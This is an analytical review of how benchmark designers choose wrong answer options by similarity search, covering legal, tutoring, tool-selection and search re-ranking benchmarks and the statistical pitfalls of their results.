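The Court hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Its judgments give the facts first and then the legal reasoning in numbered paragraphs, which Chlapanis and colleagues call arguments. On each issue, the judges restate what the parties argued and then apply the law to the facts. The stem of an item is a summary of the facts followed by up to three consecutive arguments, and the test-taker must choose the argument that comes next. The key is the first argument after the parties' arguments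 in which the judges apply the law to the case. Chlapanis and colleagues picked this point because, in their experience, it is the hardest to predict. A program could find these arguments because legal experts had already labelled every argument by speaker and function for an earlier dataset. The arguments come from 191 cases, mostly about private and family life.

### From a ranked list to three distractors

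The candidate wrong options for each item are the keys from the other 190 cases. Judges wrote all of them at the same stage of a judgment, so they resemble the item's own key in style. Excluding other texts from the item's own case removes those most likely to be right by accident.

A small OpenAI model computes an embedding for every candidate, and a program ranks the candidates by cosine similarity to the key. It then discards any candidate whose similarity to the key or to a higher-ranked candidate exceeds 0.8. The top three that remain become the distractors. Comparing candidates with one another matters because a test-taker can rule out two options that mean the same thing.

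Chlapanis and colleagues set the similarity limit by ranking the candidates for a few keys and reading them. Candidates above 0.9 were almost identical to the key, and those between 0.85 and 0.9 shared several words with it. They saw no such problem below 0.85, so the limit of 0.8 leaves a small margin. In one of their examples, the key is a stock phrase saying that the complaint "is not manifestly ill-founded", a finding that lets a complaint go forward.

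| Candidate, in paraphrase | Cosine with the key | Result with a limit of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The application is not manifestly ill-founded | 0.95 | discarded |
| The Court has examined the complaints under Articles 5 and 6 | 0.85 | discarded |
| This part of the application raises important questions of law | 0.79 | allowed, unless too close to a higher-ranked candidate |
| The Government gave reasons for declaring the complaint inadmissible | 0.73 | allowed, on the same condition |

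The reading was a check on wording, so it might not catch a candidate that is also correct. The candidate at 0.79 is under the limit, but a judge could write either sentence at this point, because a complaint that raises important questions of law is not manifestly ill-founded. The rule also discards the candidate at 0.85, which would be plainly wrong in a case that has nothing to do with Articles 5 and 6. CaseHOLD's limit of 0.75 on TF-IDF similarity can likewise keep correct candidates and discard wrong ones. Chlapanis and colleagues leave the effect of the limit to future work.

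### A case from Croatia

The only item printed in full concerns a Croatian woman whose husband, B, had abused and threatened her for years. Croatian courts convicted him, but the authorities did not enforce his sentence or make sure he got psychiatric treatment. In the last argument of the stem, the Court "takes note of B's repeated violent behaviour". In the key, the Court takes further note of psychiatric reports on B describing severe post-traumatic stress and a tendency towards violence. One distractor divides a man's stay in a mental hospital into two periods. Another is about police who, on the instructions of the Krasnogvardiyskyy Court, asked an applicant's neighbours about his character. In the third, a woman complains that the authorities ordered her to undergo a psychiatric examination and detained her for 83 days.

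All four options involve psychiatry, so the search succeeded in finding distractors on the same topic. But in every distractor the person under examination or in hospital is the applicant, while in this case it is her husband. Noticing this takes careful reading but no knowledge of human rights law. Cruder cues also point to the key, which is the only option that mentions B or contains the word "violence". Its "takes further note" also follows directly from the "takes note" in the stem.

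The CommScope item in CaseHOLD had the same weakness, because that search also used the key as the query. A better search method does not remove this weakness. GPT-4o chose the key, and its written explanation dismissed the distractors as unrelated to the facts of the case, though such explanations do not reliably show how a model reached its answer. Distractors from other cases will often mention the people, dates and places of those cases.

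### Scores in 2024

Chlapanis and colleagues tested seven models, all of them now old. GPT-4o scored highest at 75.8%, followed by Mistral's 8x22B model at 69.8% and Llama 3.1 70B at 67.2%. Mistral 7B scored lowest at 49.6%. Corrected for guessing, the scores range from 0.33 to 0.68.

GPT-4o summarised the facts of each case for the question stems, because some of the models could not process the full text. With the complete facts, GPT-4o gained 2.1 points and Llama 3.1 70B gained 6.1, so the summaries may have favoured OpenAI's models.

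The seven models ranked in the same order as on LegalBench. This is weak support for the benchmark at best, since models that differ so much in size would probably rank similarly on many tests. A human score would be more useful, but there is none. Without one, it is unclear how many of GPT-4o's errors were on items with two defensible answers.

In March 2025, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning* used the task in a comparison of nine models, including the early reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1. It reported that, on English-language tasks, even those two struggled with judicial ethics and complex tax calculations.

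### A limit of 0.8 means something different for each encoder

A designer who follows this procedure with another encoder cannot reuse the same similarity value. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six common encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The encoders ordered the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations to the human ratings of 0.81 to 0.86. But pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 with one encoder and 0.19 with another.

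People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or more. A cosine threshold of 0.8 selected 17.5% of the pairs with the encoder all-mpnet and 84.5% with gte-base. If a designer used gte-base with the threshold from *LAR-ECHR*, the program would discard candidates that people consider barely related to the key, and the remaining distractors would be easy. With all-mpnet, the program would instead keep some candidates that people consider very similar to the key. Of the pairs all-mpnet selected, people rated 73.4% at 0.8 or more. Those are 12.8% of all pairs, so the threshold missed nearly half of the 24.5% it should have selected.

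Two other papers also found, with different material, that a similarity threshold suited to one encoder may not suit another. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) treats a similarity of 0.71 as a strong match with one small encoder but needs about 0.92 for similar quality with another. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), a benchmark that matches idioms across languages, scored 18,785 pairs with two encoders. The two rankings largely agreed (rank correlation 0.78), but the same threshold kept very different numbers of pairs.

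Tacheny's remedy is to translate each encoder's cosine s into the human scale with a function that only ever rises, so that the ranking stays as it was. The simplest version has two constants, a and b, which are fitted to rated pairs separately for each encoder:

calibrated similarity = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

When a threshold of 0.8 on this scale was applied to new pairs, its precision, meaning the share of selected pairs that people also rated at 0.8 or more, was 80% to 85% across all six encoders. On raw cosines, precision had ranged from 29% to 73%.

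The new scale still depends on who did the rating. On two datasets whose raters had followed other instructions, the calibrated values no longer matched the ratings. Similarity is also the wrong thing to rate for distractors, because a holding and its negation are very similar but only one of them is right. It would be better to have lawyers read a few hundred candidates, mark the ones that would also be correct answers, and set the threshold where these become rare. The paper on C software chooses its threshold in a comparable way without human labels. For each encoder, it tries 200 thresholds and keeps the highest one that loses no match approved by its automatic checks.

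### PerCoR: distractors tuned to lower a model's score

A designer can also do without a similarity limit and simply skip the top few candidates. Alikhani, Bagherifard and colleagues (2025), in *PERCOR*, tried this on an English benchmark after building a Persian one with no limit at all. PerCoR, the Persian benchmark, has 106,000 items. Each stem is a passage from a website that breaks off after a conjunction such as "while" or "on the other hand", and the test-taker picks the ending. The distractors are the right endings of other items. A candidate's score combines three similarities:

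score = α × cos(stem, candidate) + β × cos(key, candidate) + (1 − α − β) × cos(stem and key together, candidate)

The search uses the stem when α is 1 and the key when β is 1. To choose the weights, Alikhani and colleagues ran 30 trials, each testing GPT-4o-mini on a set of items built with a different α and β. Ten trials used random weights, and the other 20 used weights chosen by a search method that learns from earlier trials. They kept the weights that gave GPT-4o-mini its lowest score. For the final items, they removed the key from the ranking and drew three distractors at random from the next 20 candidates.

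Using the stem in the query addresses the weakness of the Croatian item. Tuning for low accuracy is riskier, because a distractor that happens to be right also lowers accuracy, and the tuning does not separate it from one that is wrong but difficult. Alikhani and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee good items and that people may still have to remove unsolvable ones. In one of their examples, business closures have reduced the government's tax revenue, and the passage breaks off at "On the other hand". The key is that the share of wealth tax went up in the pandemic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose an ending about businesses close to shutting down because of rising costs and fear of higher taxes. They call this ending plausible in context but off the subject of tax revenue, though some readers would accept it as correct.

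The best model in 2025 was OpenAI's o3, with 92.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91.2%. Three non-expert annotators scored 89% by majority vote, with an item counted as wrong if all three disagreed. Models may beat people here because they read more carefully, but the original endings may also have been in their training data, since the passages come from public websites.

The English experiment shows more clearly how the top candidates affect an item. It uses HellaSwag, a 2019 benchmark in which the test-taker chooses the most likely ending for a description of an everyday activity. A language model wrote the original distractors. Alikhani and colleagues kept the stems and keys but replaced the distractors with the correct endings of other items. For the harder version they drew three from the top ten candidates, and for the easier version they skipped the top three and drew from the next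 20. They tuned the weights separately for each version.

| Version of HellaSwag | Human accuracy (200 items each) | Change for GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, distractors written by a model | 90% | – |
| Top three candidates skipped | 89.5% | down 5 to 7 points |
| Top three candidates allowed | 83% | down 14 to 16 points |

In the easier version, the models scored lower than with the old distractors, but people did not. Alikhani and colleagues conclude that the models had partly relied on traces of machine writing in the old distractors, which seems fair. The harder version is more doubtful, because the models lost about a further nine points but people also lost 6.5. If people failed those items because a second ending was just as good, the models probably did too, and most of their extra loss would come from bad items. With 200 items per version, the human difference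 has a margin of error of almost seven points, so the experiment is too small to show whether this happened. Still, skipping the top three looks like an easy precaution, and it needs no encoder-dependent threshold.

### TutorCaseBench: all four options rewritten

*TutorCaseBench* (2026), published in October, goes further in avoiding texts that are too close to the key. It tests whether models can choose a suitable response to a pupil who refuses to work, panics or stops paying attention. The dialogues and the interventions come from 300 published case studies. The key is something that worked for the pupil in question, and the distractors are things that worked for other pupils. The retrieval score for a candidate is

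score = context similarity × (1 − behaviour similarity) × (1 − intervention similarity)

The last factor uses the candidate's highest similarity to any intervention that worked for the pupil. A candidate with similarities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4 scores 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.34. If the intervention similarity were 0.9 instead of 0.4, the score would fall to 0.06. The search therefore favours a similar classroom with a different problem and a different solution, so the distractors are not the key's nearest neighbours.

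Gemini 3.1 Pro then chooses three of the ten best candidates. Its instructions allow it to reject a candidate only if the action is impossible in the setting or nearly the same as an intervention that worked. They also require exactly three distractors, so a candidate that should be rejected can still be included when fewer than three pass.

Finally, the same model rewrites all four options. It replaces subjects, materials and names with those of the dialogue and evens out length and tone, but keeps the method that each option describes. This removes a cue that the Croatian item still has. The key comes from the same case as the dialogue, so without rewriting it might be the only option about fractions in a lesson on fractions. Rewriting the key also avoids a problem in OmniVCBench, which rewrites only the distractors and so leaves the key as the one option with a different writer. This kind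 of rewriting would be harder to apply to court judgments, because changing the names and facts in a real argument could change whether it is right.

The rewriting could also introduce a cue, because Gemini's prompt identifies the correct option and includes instructions to keep it suitable for the pupil and not to soften what is wrong with the others. Gemini may inadvertently fit the correct option a little more closely to the dialogue or make the wrong options a little clumsier. This would be label leakage, in which the way an item was built gives the test-taker information about the right answer. As precautions, the designers show Gemini only the action in each option, without the reasons for it, and forbid it to add claims that an action works.

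The scores show no sign of a strong leak. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 62.6% of the items right, slightly less than the top model, Claude Opus 4.7 (63.0%), and slightly more than GPT-5.5 (62.4%), so it gained no obvious advantage from having written the options. This comparison would not reveal a weaker cue that all models can use. Testing the models on the options without the dialogue would be more direct.

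False negatives are probably the larger problem. An intervention that helped one pupil may well help another, and *TutorCaseBench* states that a wrong option is not necessarily ineffective. On 17.5% of the 2,537 items, all 11 models were wrong, and on 40.3% of those, about 179 items, they all chose the same distractor. Eleven independent guesses among three distractors would agree about once in 59,000 times, so chance does not explain the agreement. The models may share a mistake, or the distractor may be a good answer. The benchmark's reviewers checked the dialogues and their supporting evidence, but not the multiple-choice options.

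A second set of 751 items pairs an intervention that worked with one that failed for the same pupil. The models scored between 85.8% and 93.1% on these items, or 0.72 to 0.86 after correction for guessing, compared with a best corrected score of 0.51 on the four-option items. Models do much better when the case study documents that the distractor failed, although Gemini rewrote these options too, again with information about which intervention had worked.

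### CHARM: sorting items by similarity

None of these benchmarks directly measures how much harder a similar distractor makes an item. Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to find out in *CHARM*, which tests whether a model playing a character, such as Shakespeare, stays within what the character could know. They computed the cosine similarity between each distractor and the correct answer, then compared accuracy on the 20% of questions with the most similar distractors and the 20% with the least similar. A language model wrote the distractors, so the comparison does not test retrieved ones.

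All six models did worse on the questions with similar distractors. The gap averaged 7.5 points, ranging from 1.8 for Qwen3 to 16.3 for Llama. Han and colleagues conclude that close distractors make the benchmark harder.

That may be true, but the two groups contain different questions. Part of the prompt for writing distractors asks for small edits to the correct answer. Changing one word usually has little effect on the embedding of a long answer, but can change that of a two-word answer a lot. Questions with long answers may therefore end up in the high-similarity group, and they may also ask about more obscure facts. A model might get 50% on obscure questions and 80% on the rest, whatever the distractors. If obscure questions make up 60% of one group and 30% of the other, the model would score 62% and 71%. This nine-point gap is larger than four of the six that Han and colleagues found,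 even though similarity has no effect on the scores in this example. The bias could also be in the opposite direction and hide a real effect.

Swapping only the distractors within an item avoids the problem, because the stem and the key stay the same and any difference in accuracy has to come from the distractors. The two new versions of HellaSwag come close to this design, and experiments on tool selection use it to compare random distractors with similar ones.

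## Tool selection: random tools against similar ones

An AI agent acts through tools, software functions such as a flight search or a calendar. The developer gives the language model a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the inputs it needs. The model answers a user's request by naming one tool and filling in its inputs. This makes choosing a tool a multiple-choice item: the request is the stem, the tools are the options, and the tool the benchmark's designers intended is the key. Unlike most exam-takers, the model can also call no tool.

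Tool catalogues are well suited to mining for distractors. *ToolSense* (Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues, 2026) uses one with 46,980 entries, all short and in the same format, so style seldom reveals which options are distractors. Catalogues also contain many similar tools. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) pools 370 functions from a standard test of tool calling, including `calc_area_triangle`, `calculate_triangle_area` and `calculate_area`.

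Mined distractors are also realistic here, because the wrong tools an agent sees in normal use are often search results too. A hundred tool descriptions take up roughly 20,000 tokens, so developers often use the request to search them with BM25 or embeddings and show the model only the top few results.

### The same requests with one, two or five tools

In *Mem2ActBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the stem and key of each item and changed only the distractors. Their benchmark has 400 requests that depend on earlier conversations. For example, a user mentions a budget of $500 and later asks for a flight that fits "the budget I mentioned earlier", and the model has to call the right tool with a price of 500.

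Each request came with the right tool alone, or with the right tool and either one or four wrong ones. The wrong tools were either picked at random from the tool library or were the closest in meaning to the right tool. The similarity search therefore used the correct answer as its query, as in CaseHOLD and *LAR-ECHR*. Shen and colleagues do not name the encoder for this step, but their other embedding searches use BGE-M3.

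| Tools shown | Wrong tools | Chose the right tool | Right tool and all inputs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 94.5% | 18.25% |
| 2 | random | 95.5% | 18.0% |
| 5 | random | 93.5% | 17.0% |
| 2 | similar | 78.0% | 16.5% |
| 5 | similar | 69.75% | 14.25% |

Adding four random tools lowered the model's score by one point (four requests), while adding four similar tools lowered it by almost 25 points (99 requests). The margin of error on each figure is below five points, far too small to explain the difference.

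The results are reported without the model's name. The paper's main experiments use three sizes of Qwen2.5, a 2024 model family, with settings that make its output repeatable. A current model would probably show a smaller drop, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

With only one tool on the list, the model scored 94.5%, presumably because on the other 22 requests it called nothing or wrote a call that the program could not read. If we leave those 22 out, the model chose correctly 82.5% of the time with one similar tool beside the right one, and 73.8% of the time with four. Corrected for guessing, these scores are 0.65 and 0.67. One similar tool therefore lowered the corrected score about as much as four did, and the further fall in accuracy from two tools to five is no larger than we would expect from a model that guesses when it is unsure.

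The last column of the table shows that the model had more trouble filling in the inputs than choosing the tool. Even with one tool on the list, it got the whole call right on only 73 of the 400 requests. Failing to choose the right tool on 99 requests reduced the number of fully correct calls by only 16, because the model would have got the inputs wrong on most of those requests anyway. Among calls to the right tool, the average score for the inputs also fell, from 29.9 with one tool to 22.6 with five similar ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that similar tools also interfere with filling in the inputs. This may be true, but the two averages cover different sets of requests.

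### More options or harder ones

Five tools is a short list. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, tested models on lists of 4 to 100 options, using Korean spelling instead of tools. The model had to find the one sentence with an error. The 30 faulty sentences stayed the same, while the correct sentences around them came either from an easy pool or from a full pool that also included harder sentences. For each faulty sentence and list length, they ran 1,000 random draws. These are the scores after correction for guessing:

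| Model | 4 options, easy pool | 100 options, easy pool | 4 options, full pool | 100 options, full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| A.X 4.0 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

For the Korean model A.X 4.0, lengthening the list with easy sentences lowered the score by 0.02, and switching to the full pool with four options lowered it by 0.12. Doing both lowered it by 0.41, far more than the sum of the two separate drops.

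The correction for guessing removes the effect of luck, but a longer list also gives a model more chances to be misled. If each distractor independently had a 1% chance of misleading the model, its accuracy would be 97% with three distractors and 37% with 99. If the chance were 0.01%, its accuracy would still be 99% with 99 distractors. Adding random tools probably did so little harm in *Mem2ActBench* because hardly any of them could mislead the model.

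The two pools differ in features such as sentence length and grammar, not in similarity to the key. Lee and Son also took the faulty sentences from the full range of difficulty. Some may therefore have stood out among the easy sentences as unusually long or complex, and losing that cue could explain part of the gap between the pools.

A list of 100 sentences also makes the prompt long, so Lee and Son tested the effect of length by adding irrelevant text. For both Gemini models and A.X 4.0, accuracy at 100 options varied by less than 14 points across eight kinds of padding, which suggests that length was not their main problem. HyperCLOVA X Think's accuracy varied by up to 47 points. With 100 options from the full pool, it also picked one of the first ten 53 percentage points too often, and EXAONE did so 31 points too often. This bias toward early options partly explains their very low scores.

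### Five levels of similarity in ToolMATH

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) graded the similarity of wrong tools more finely in *TOOLMATH*. They turned worked solutions to competition problems into 12,369 tools, each a small mathematical function. A model gets the tools that a problem needs, mixed with 5 to 50 wrong ones. The wrong tools are chosen at random from other branches of mathematics at level 1, from the whole pool at level 2, and from the same branch at level 3. Level 4 uses the tools whose names and descriptions are nearest to those of a right tool by embedding. Level 5 ranks tools by how many mathematical keywords they share with the right ones and uses embedding similarity only to break ties.

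The table gives the share of problems that a model still solved with wrong tools on the list, out of those it had solved with the right tools alone.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.0% | 89.6% | 89.4% | 90.8% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.1% | 67.7% | 66.8% | 77.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3% | 94.8% | 90.3% | 89.6% | 86.9% |

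Only Qwen2.5 shows the expected decline. GPT-4o-mini did about equally well at every level, and Llama 3 did better with similar tools than with random ones. Choi and colleagues report that similar tools do more harm on problems with many dependent steps, but the evidence is weak. The accuracies they report for problems of eight or more steps are all multiples of one seventh, so there are probably only seven such problems.

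This doesn't contradict *Mem2ActBench*, because ToolMATH scores the final answer instead of the choice of tool. A model can ignore the tools and do the mathematics itself. When the list held the right tools and five others, GPT-5 called a tool on only 5% of problems, and it answered 99% correctly. Claude 4.6 answered 97.8% correctly even without the right tools. Testing whether similar tools mislead a model requires checking which tool it called.

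### When the wrong tool also works

The main objection to using similar tools as wrong options is that one of them may do the job. At least two of the 370 functions in the pool can find the area of a triangle, but the answer key lists only one, so a model that picks another suitable function is marked wrong.

Even tools that look unrelated to a problem can help solve it. Choi and colleagues give examples of problems that models solved with the right tools removed. To add multiples of two complex numbers, Qwen2.5 treated each number as a point in the plane and used a tool for adding vectors. To find where a cubic expression equals zero, GPT-4o-mini used a tool for a different kind of equation and set five constants to turn that equation into the one it needed.

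More than one tool might work for a request in *Mem2ActBench* because of how the requests were made. A language model chose the right tool from candidates found by BM25 and embedding search, and another model then wrote a request for that tool, deliberately leaving out details. Human experts checked whether requests could be completed without the earlier conversations, but the paper doesn't describe any check on whether the similar tools would also have worked.

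Still, false negatives would have to be very common to explain the whole effect. With one similar tool on the list, the model chose the right tool on 66 fewer requests than when the right tool was listed alone. If two tools are equally good, a model should pick the marked one about half the time. False negatives would therefore account for all 66 only if about 132 of the 400 requests, a third of the benchmark, had a similar tool that works just as well. This seems too many, though someone should read those 66 requests to check.

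Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools*, try to rule out such cases by checking whether each wrong tool can run. They test models that control robots on 100 tool-selection items with four options each. An embedding search finds the tools whose descriptions are most similar to that of the right tool, and at least two of the three wrong tools come from the same category as the right one. They discard any candidate that could run in the robot's current state and complete the task, and they say they keep only tools that cannot run in that state. A grasp planner, for instance, needs the object's location, so it cannot be the right choice before the robot has located the object, however well its description fits.

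Their own example follows this rule only loosely. The task is to detect an object on a table, and the right tool is an object detector. The distractors are the grasp planner, a depth estimator, and a tool that divides an image into labelled regions. Nothing in the example prevents the last two from running. Zhou and colleagues reject them because their output is wrong for the task, but that is a matter of judgement, since someone might reasonably use labelled regions to find an object.

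If the rule were applied strictly, the correct tool would be the only one that could run, and a model could pick it without reading the task. It would be better to include some distractors that run but give the wrong result, and to have people check those.

Eight models scored between 45% and 74% on these items, or 0.27 to 0.65 after correction for guessing. Zhou and colleagues did not test the same items with random tools as the wrong options, so we cannot tell how much of the difficulty comes from similarity.

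Hathidara and colleagues deal with the objection by allowing several right answers. They give a language model a tool and its nearest neighbours by embedding, and the model writes requests that one, two or three, or at least four of these tools can satisfy. Three people then picked the suitable tools from 14 candidates for each of 100 requests. Their majority view matched the benchmark's labels 85% to 94% of the time, depending on how many tools were meant to fit, so some labels are doubtful even though the model that wrote them was shown the neighbours.

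### No matching set from word search

The studies select similar tools mainly by comparing meanings, and none adds a matching set of distractors chosen for shared words. Tools with similar meanings often share words too, as "search for flights" and "search for hotels" do. A model that only matches words would do worse with such tools on the list, and so would one that understands the descriptions but confuses related functions. The drop in *Mem2ActBench* therefore doesn't show whether a model is matching words or confusing related functions.

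Separating them would require two more sets of wrong tools for the same 400 requests, one found by word search and one by embedding search. If the right tool books flights, word search might find a tool that looks up a book by its title, and embedding search might find one that cancels an airline reservation.

Level 5 of ToolMATH is a step in this direction because it ranks tools by shared keywords first. All three models retained fewer problems at level 5 than at level 4, by 1.2 to 4.3 points. But counting shared keywords produces many ties, which level 5 breaks by embedding similarity, so the two lists may overlap a lot. Unlike BM25, the keyword count doesn't adjust for length, so it also favours tools with long descriptions.

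Repantis and colleagues come closest to comparing the two kinds of search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked one tool from a list of five, drawn from the pool of 370 functions. When the right tool was on the list, Claude chose it 87.1% of the time with lists from BM25 and 84.6% with lists from embedding search. Both searches used the request as the query, but they found the right tool for different requests, so the two scores do not cover the same items.

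The tools also stayed in the order of the search results. The right tool came first in 78 of the 101 BM25 lists that contained it, so always picking the first tool would have scored 77%. Claude chose correctly in 61% of the other 23 lists, compared with 50% of the equivalent lists from embedding search. With so few requests, these differences are too small to show which kind of distractor misleads the model more.

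## Search re-rankers: when word overlap points to the wrong text

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked one tool from five search results, it acted as a re-ranker, a language model that reorders the passages a search has found. A re-ranker is too slow to read a million passages, so it gets only the top few dozen from a fast search such as BM25. Each query and its passages form a multiple-choice item. Nobody has to mine the distractors, because the search returns texts that resemble the query whether or not they answer it.

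In *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested whether six re-rankers were worth the resources they use, with BM25 as the baseline. The re-rankers were a commercial product from Cohere, three open models (BGE, Jina turbo and Jina base), and the general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. BM25 took half a minute on a laptop to do a job that took GPT-4o more than two hours.

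The queries came from three datasets. Natural Questions (NQ) has questions that people typed into a search engine, each with paragraphs from one Wikipedia page, 16 on average. LitQA2 has 124 questions about biology papers, each with the paragraphs of the relevant paper, 145 on average. DRUID has 875 claims that fact-checkers have examined, each with two to five passages from the web. A DRUID passage counts as right if it contains enough information to support or refute the claim, and about half do.

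### The separation score

Hagström and colleagues suspected that wrong passages with many of the query's words were causing errors, so they defined a score for how far these passages outdo the right ones. Take a query q, passages p1 to pn, labels y1 to yn (1 for a right passage, 0 for a wrong one) and any similarity measure S. Then

D_S(q, p, y) = (highest S(q, pi) among passages with yi = 1) − (highest S(q, pi) among passages with yi = 0)

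If S is BM25, the score is positive when BM25 ranks a right passage first and negative when it ranks a wrong one first.

The six sentences in the Mill Street pool can serve as passages for checking the claim "The bank closed the branch because customers stayed away". Only the sentence about the lender's shorter opening hours is evidence for the claim, and its BM25 score is 0. The highest-scoring wrong passage, the sentence about the river bank, scores 3.37. The separation score is therefore 0 − 3.37 = −3.37, and word search ranks the wrong passage first. With the illustrative cosines, the separation score is 0.74 − 0.61 = 0.13, so embedding search ranks the evidence first.

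Real cases are similar. One claim in DRUID is that George Washington called government "a dangerous servant and a fearful master". The right passage reads "There is no record of Washington ever making this statement." A wrong passage repeats the supposed quotation and traces its imagery to a proverb from 1562. The separation score for this example is −3.59.

### What the re-rankers got wrong

The table gives the share of queries for which each system ranked a correct passage first. The "DRUID, score below −0.5" column covers only the 20% of DRUID claims with separation scores that low. In the last column, the query asked whether the claim was accurate and named the person who made it, instead of giving the claim alone.

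| System | NQ | LitQA2 | DRUID | DRUID, score below −0.5 | DRUID, reworded query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 65% | 76% | 68% | 10% | 69% |
| BGE | 68% | 78% | 73% | 24% | 77% |
| Jina turbo | 56% | 61% | 69% | 13% | 72% |
| Jina base | 68% | 65% | 65% | 18% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 51% | 72% | 34% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 50% | 73% | 32% | 83% |
| BM25 | 46% | 67% | 66% | 0% | 68% |

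BGE was also less accurate on all three datasets when the separation score was below −0.5. At −0.5 or higher, it was right on 85% of NQ queries, 92% of LitQA2 queries and 85% of DRUID claims. Below −0.5, it was right on 31%, 47% and 24%, though the LitQA2 figure is based on fewer than 40 questions. The cut-off is rough because BM25 scores tend to grow with the length of the query, so a gap of 0.5 may be almost a tie for a long query and a clear loss for a short one.

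BM25 gets every query below the cut-off wrong by definition, so random guessing is a better baseline there. NQ has one right passage among 16 on average, so 31% is a good result, and BGE evidently finds many answers that word search misses. Each DRUID claim has at most five passages, at least one of them right, so guessing would score at least 20%. Cohere and Jina turbo scored 10% and 13%, which is so far below chance that something must be drawing them to the wrong passages. A particular reason in Cohere's case is that DRUID's passages were collected with Cohere's re-ranker, so every wrong passage is one that it had already ranked highly.

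Shared words may not be the whole explanation even for the others. Many correct passages with low scores also make little sense on their own. For one NQ question about the cast of an Indian television series, the correct passage is a list of actors that doesn't include the series' name. When Hagström and colleagues put the page title in front of each passage, Jina base rose from 68% to 78% on NQ and BGE from 68% to 76%, while GPT-4o stayed at 85%.

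GPT-4o's lead on NQ may come partly from how the lists were built. NQ's annotators marked only the first paragraph that contains the answer, so Hagström and colleagues dropped all later paragraphs to avoid treating a second right answer as wrong. The right passage is therefore the last one kept from the page. GPT-4o reads the whole list at once, so if the list kept the page's order, any preference for late entries would have helped it.

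The last column of the table matters most for the claim in the paper's title. If a query is only a claim, a passage that repeats it is relevant in the ordinary sense, and ranking that passage higher is not an obvious mistake. When the query asked whether the claim was accurate, GPT-4o gained ten points, BM25 two and Cohere one. Queries that didn't state what the searcher wanted therefore explain a good part of GPT-4o's poor results on DRUID, but less of Cohere's.

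### Where BM25 kept up

Every re-ranker beat BM25 on NQ, but only Cohere and BGE did so on LitQA2. The two GPT models fell well behind there, probably because the papers were too long for them to process at once. On DRUID with the original query, the best re-rankers scored seven points higher than BM25, and Jina base scored one point lower. Where the separation score was −0.5 or higher, BM25 got 83% of the claims right, and no re-ranker beat it by more than two points.

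BM25 still does well in some comparisons from 2026. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) tests whether systems can find the article cited by each of 1,656 statements about a slime mould. BM25 scored 0.593 on a measure based on the rank of the right article, as on MS MARCO. Two re-rankers did worse, at 0.541 and 0.566, and the best, which is built on a large language model, reached 0.707. For a statement about where the protein DymA is found in the cell, BM25 ranked the right article second, and the weakest re-ranker moved it down to 60th. A rare name such as DymA is strong evidence of what a text is about, so a re-ranker that gives less weight to exact words can do worse than BM25, which relies on them entirely.

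Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that BM25, a word-search method, matched the best of four open models at finding which passage supports a claim. They use BM25 only to propose a passage and have a separate model check it, because word search cannot distinguish support from contradiction.

*Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) measured how closely language models' rankings followed BM25's word-based rankings, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A Llama model scored 0.19 and a GPT model 0.41, so such results don't show that language models rank texts just by counting words.

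Larger models also seem to rely less on shared words. Evidence for this comes from *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022), which trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on pairs with nearly the same words. The second sentence follows from the first in only half of the pairs. It does not follow in pairs such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". A model that relies on shared words accepts every pair, so the gap in accuracy between the two halves measures how much it relies on them. The gap was 90 points for the small version of the model RoBERTa after one pass through the training data, and 4 points for the large version after six passes.

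Over the same range, accuracy on the ordinary test rose only from 85.9% to 89.3%, so researchers would have learned almost nothing about the change from that test. The improvement did not carry over to paraphrase recognition, where the same large RoBERTa still had a gap of 71 points after six passes.

### Do embeddings measure meaning apart from words?

In the Mill Street table, embedding search gives the top rank to a sentence with no shared words. Real encoders separate meaning from wording less cleanly.

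Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022) took an early look inside embedding-search encoders in *What Are You Token About?*. They studied the encoder from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, which started as BERT. BERT learns by filling in missing words, and its last layer turns a list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. They fed the encoder's embeddings of questions and passages into that layer and looked at which tokens scored highest.

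Training BERT to retrieve answers to questions made the words that a question shared with its right passage far more prominent in both embeddings. Before this training, 16% of the shared tokens were among the top 20 for the question's embedding and 8% were among the top 20 for the passage's. Afterward, the figures were 63% and 53%.

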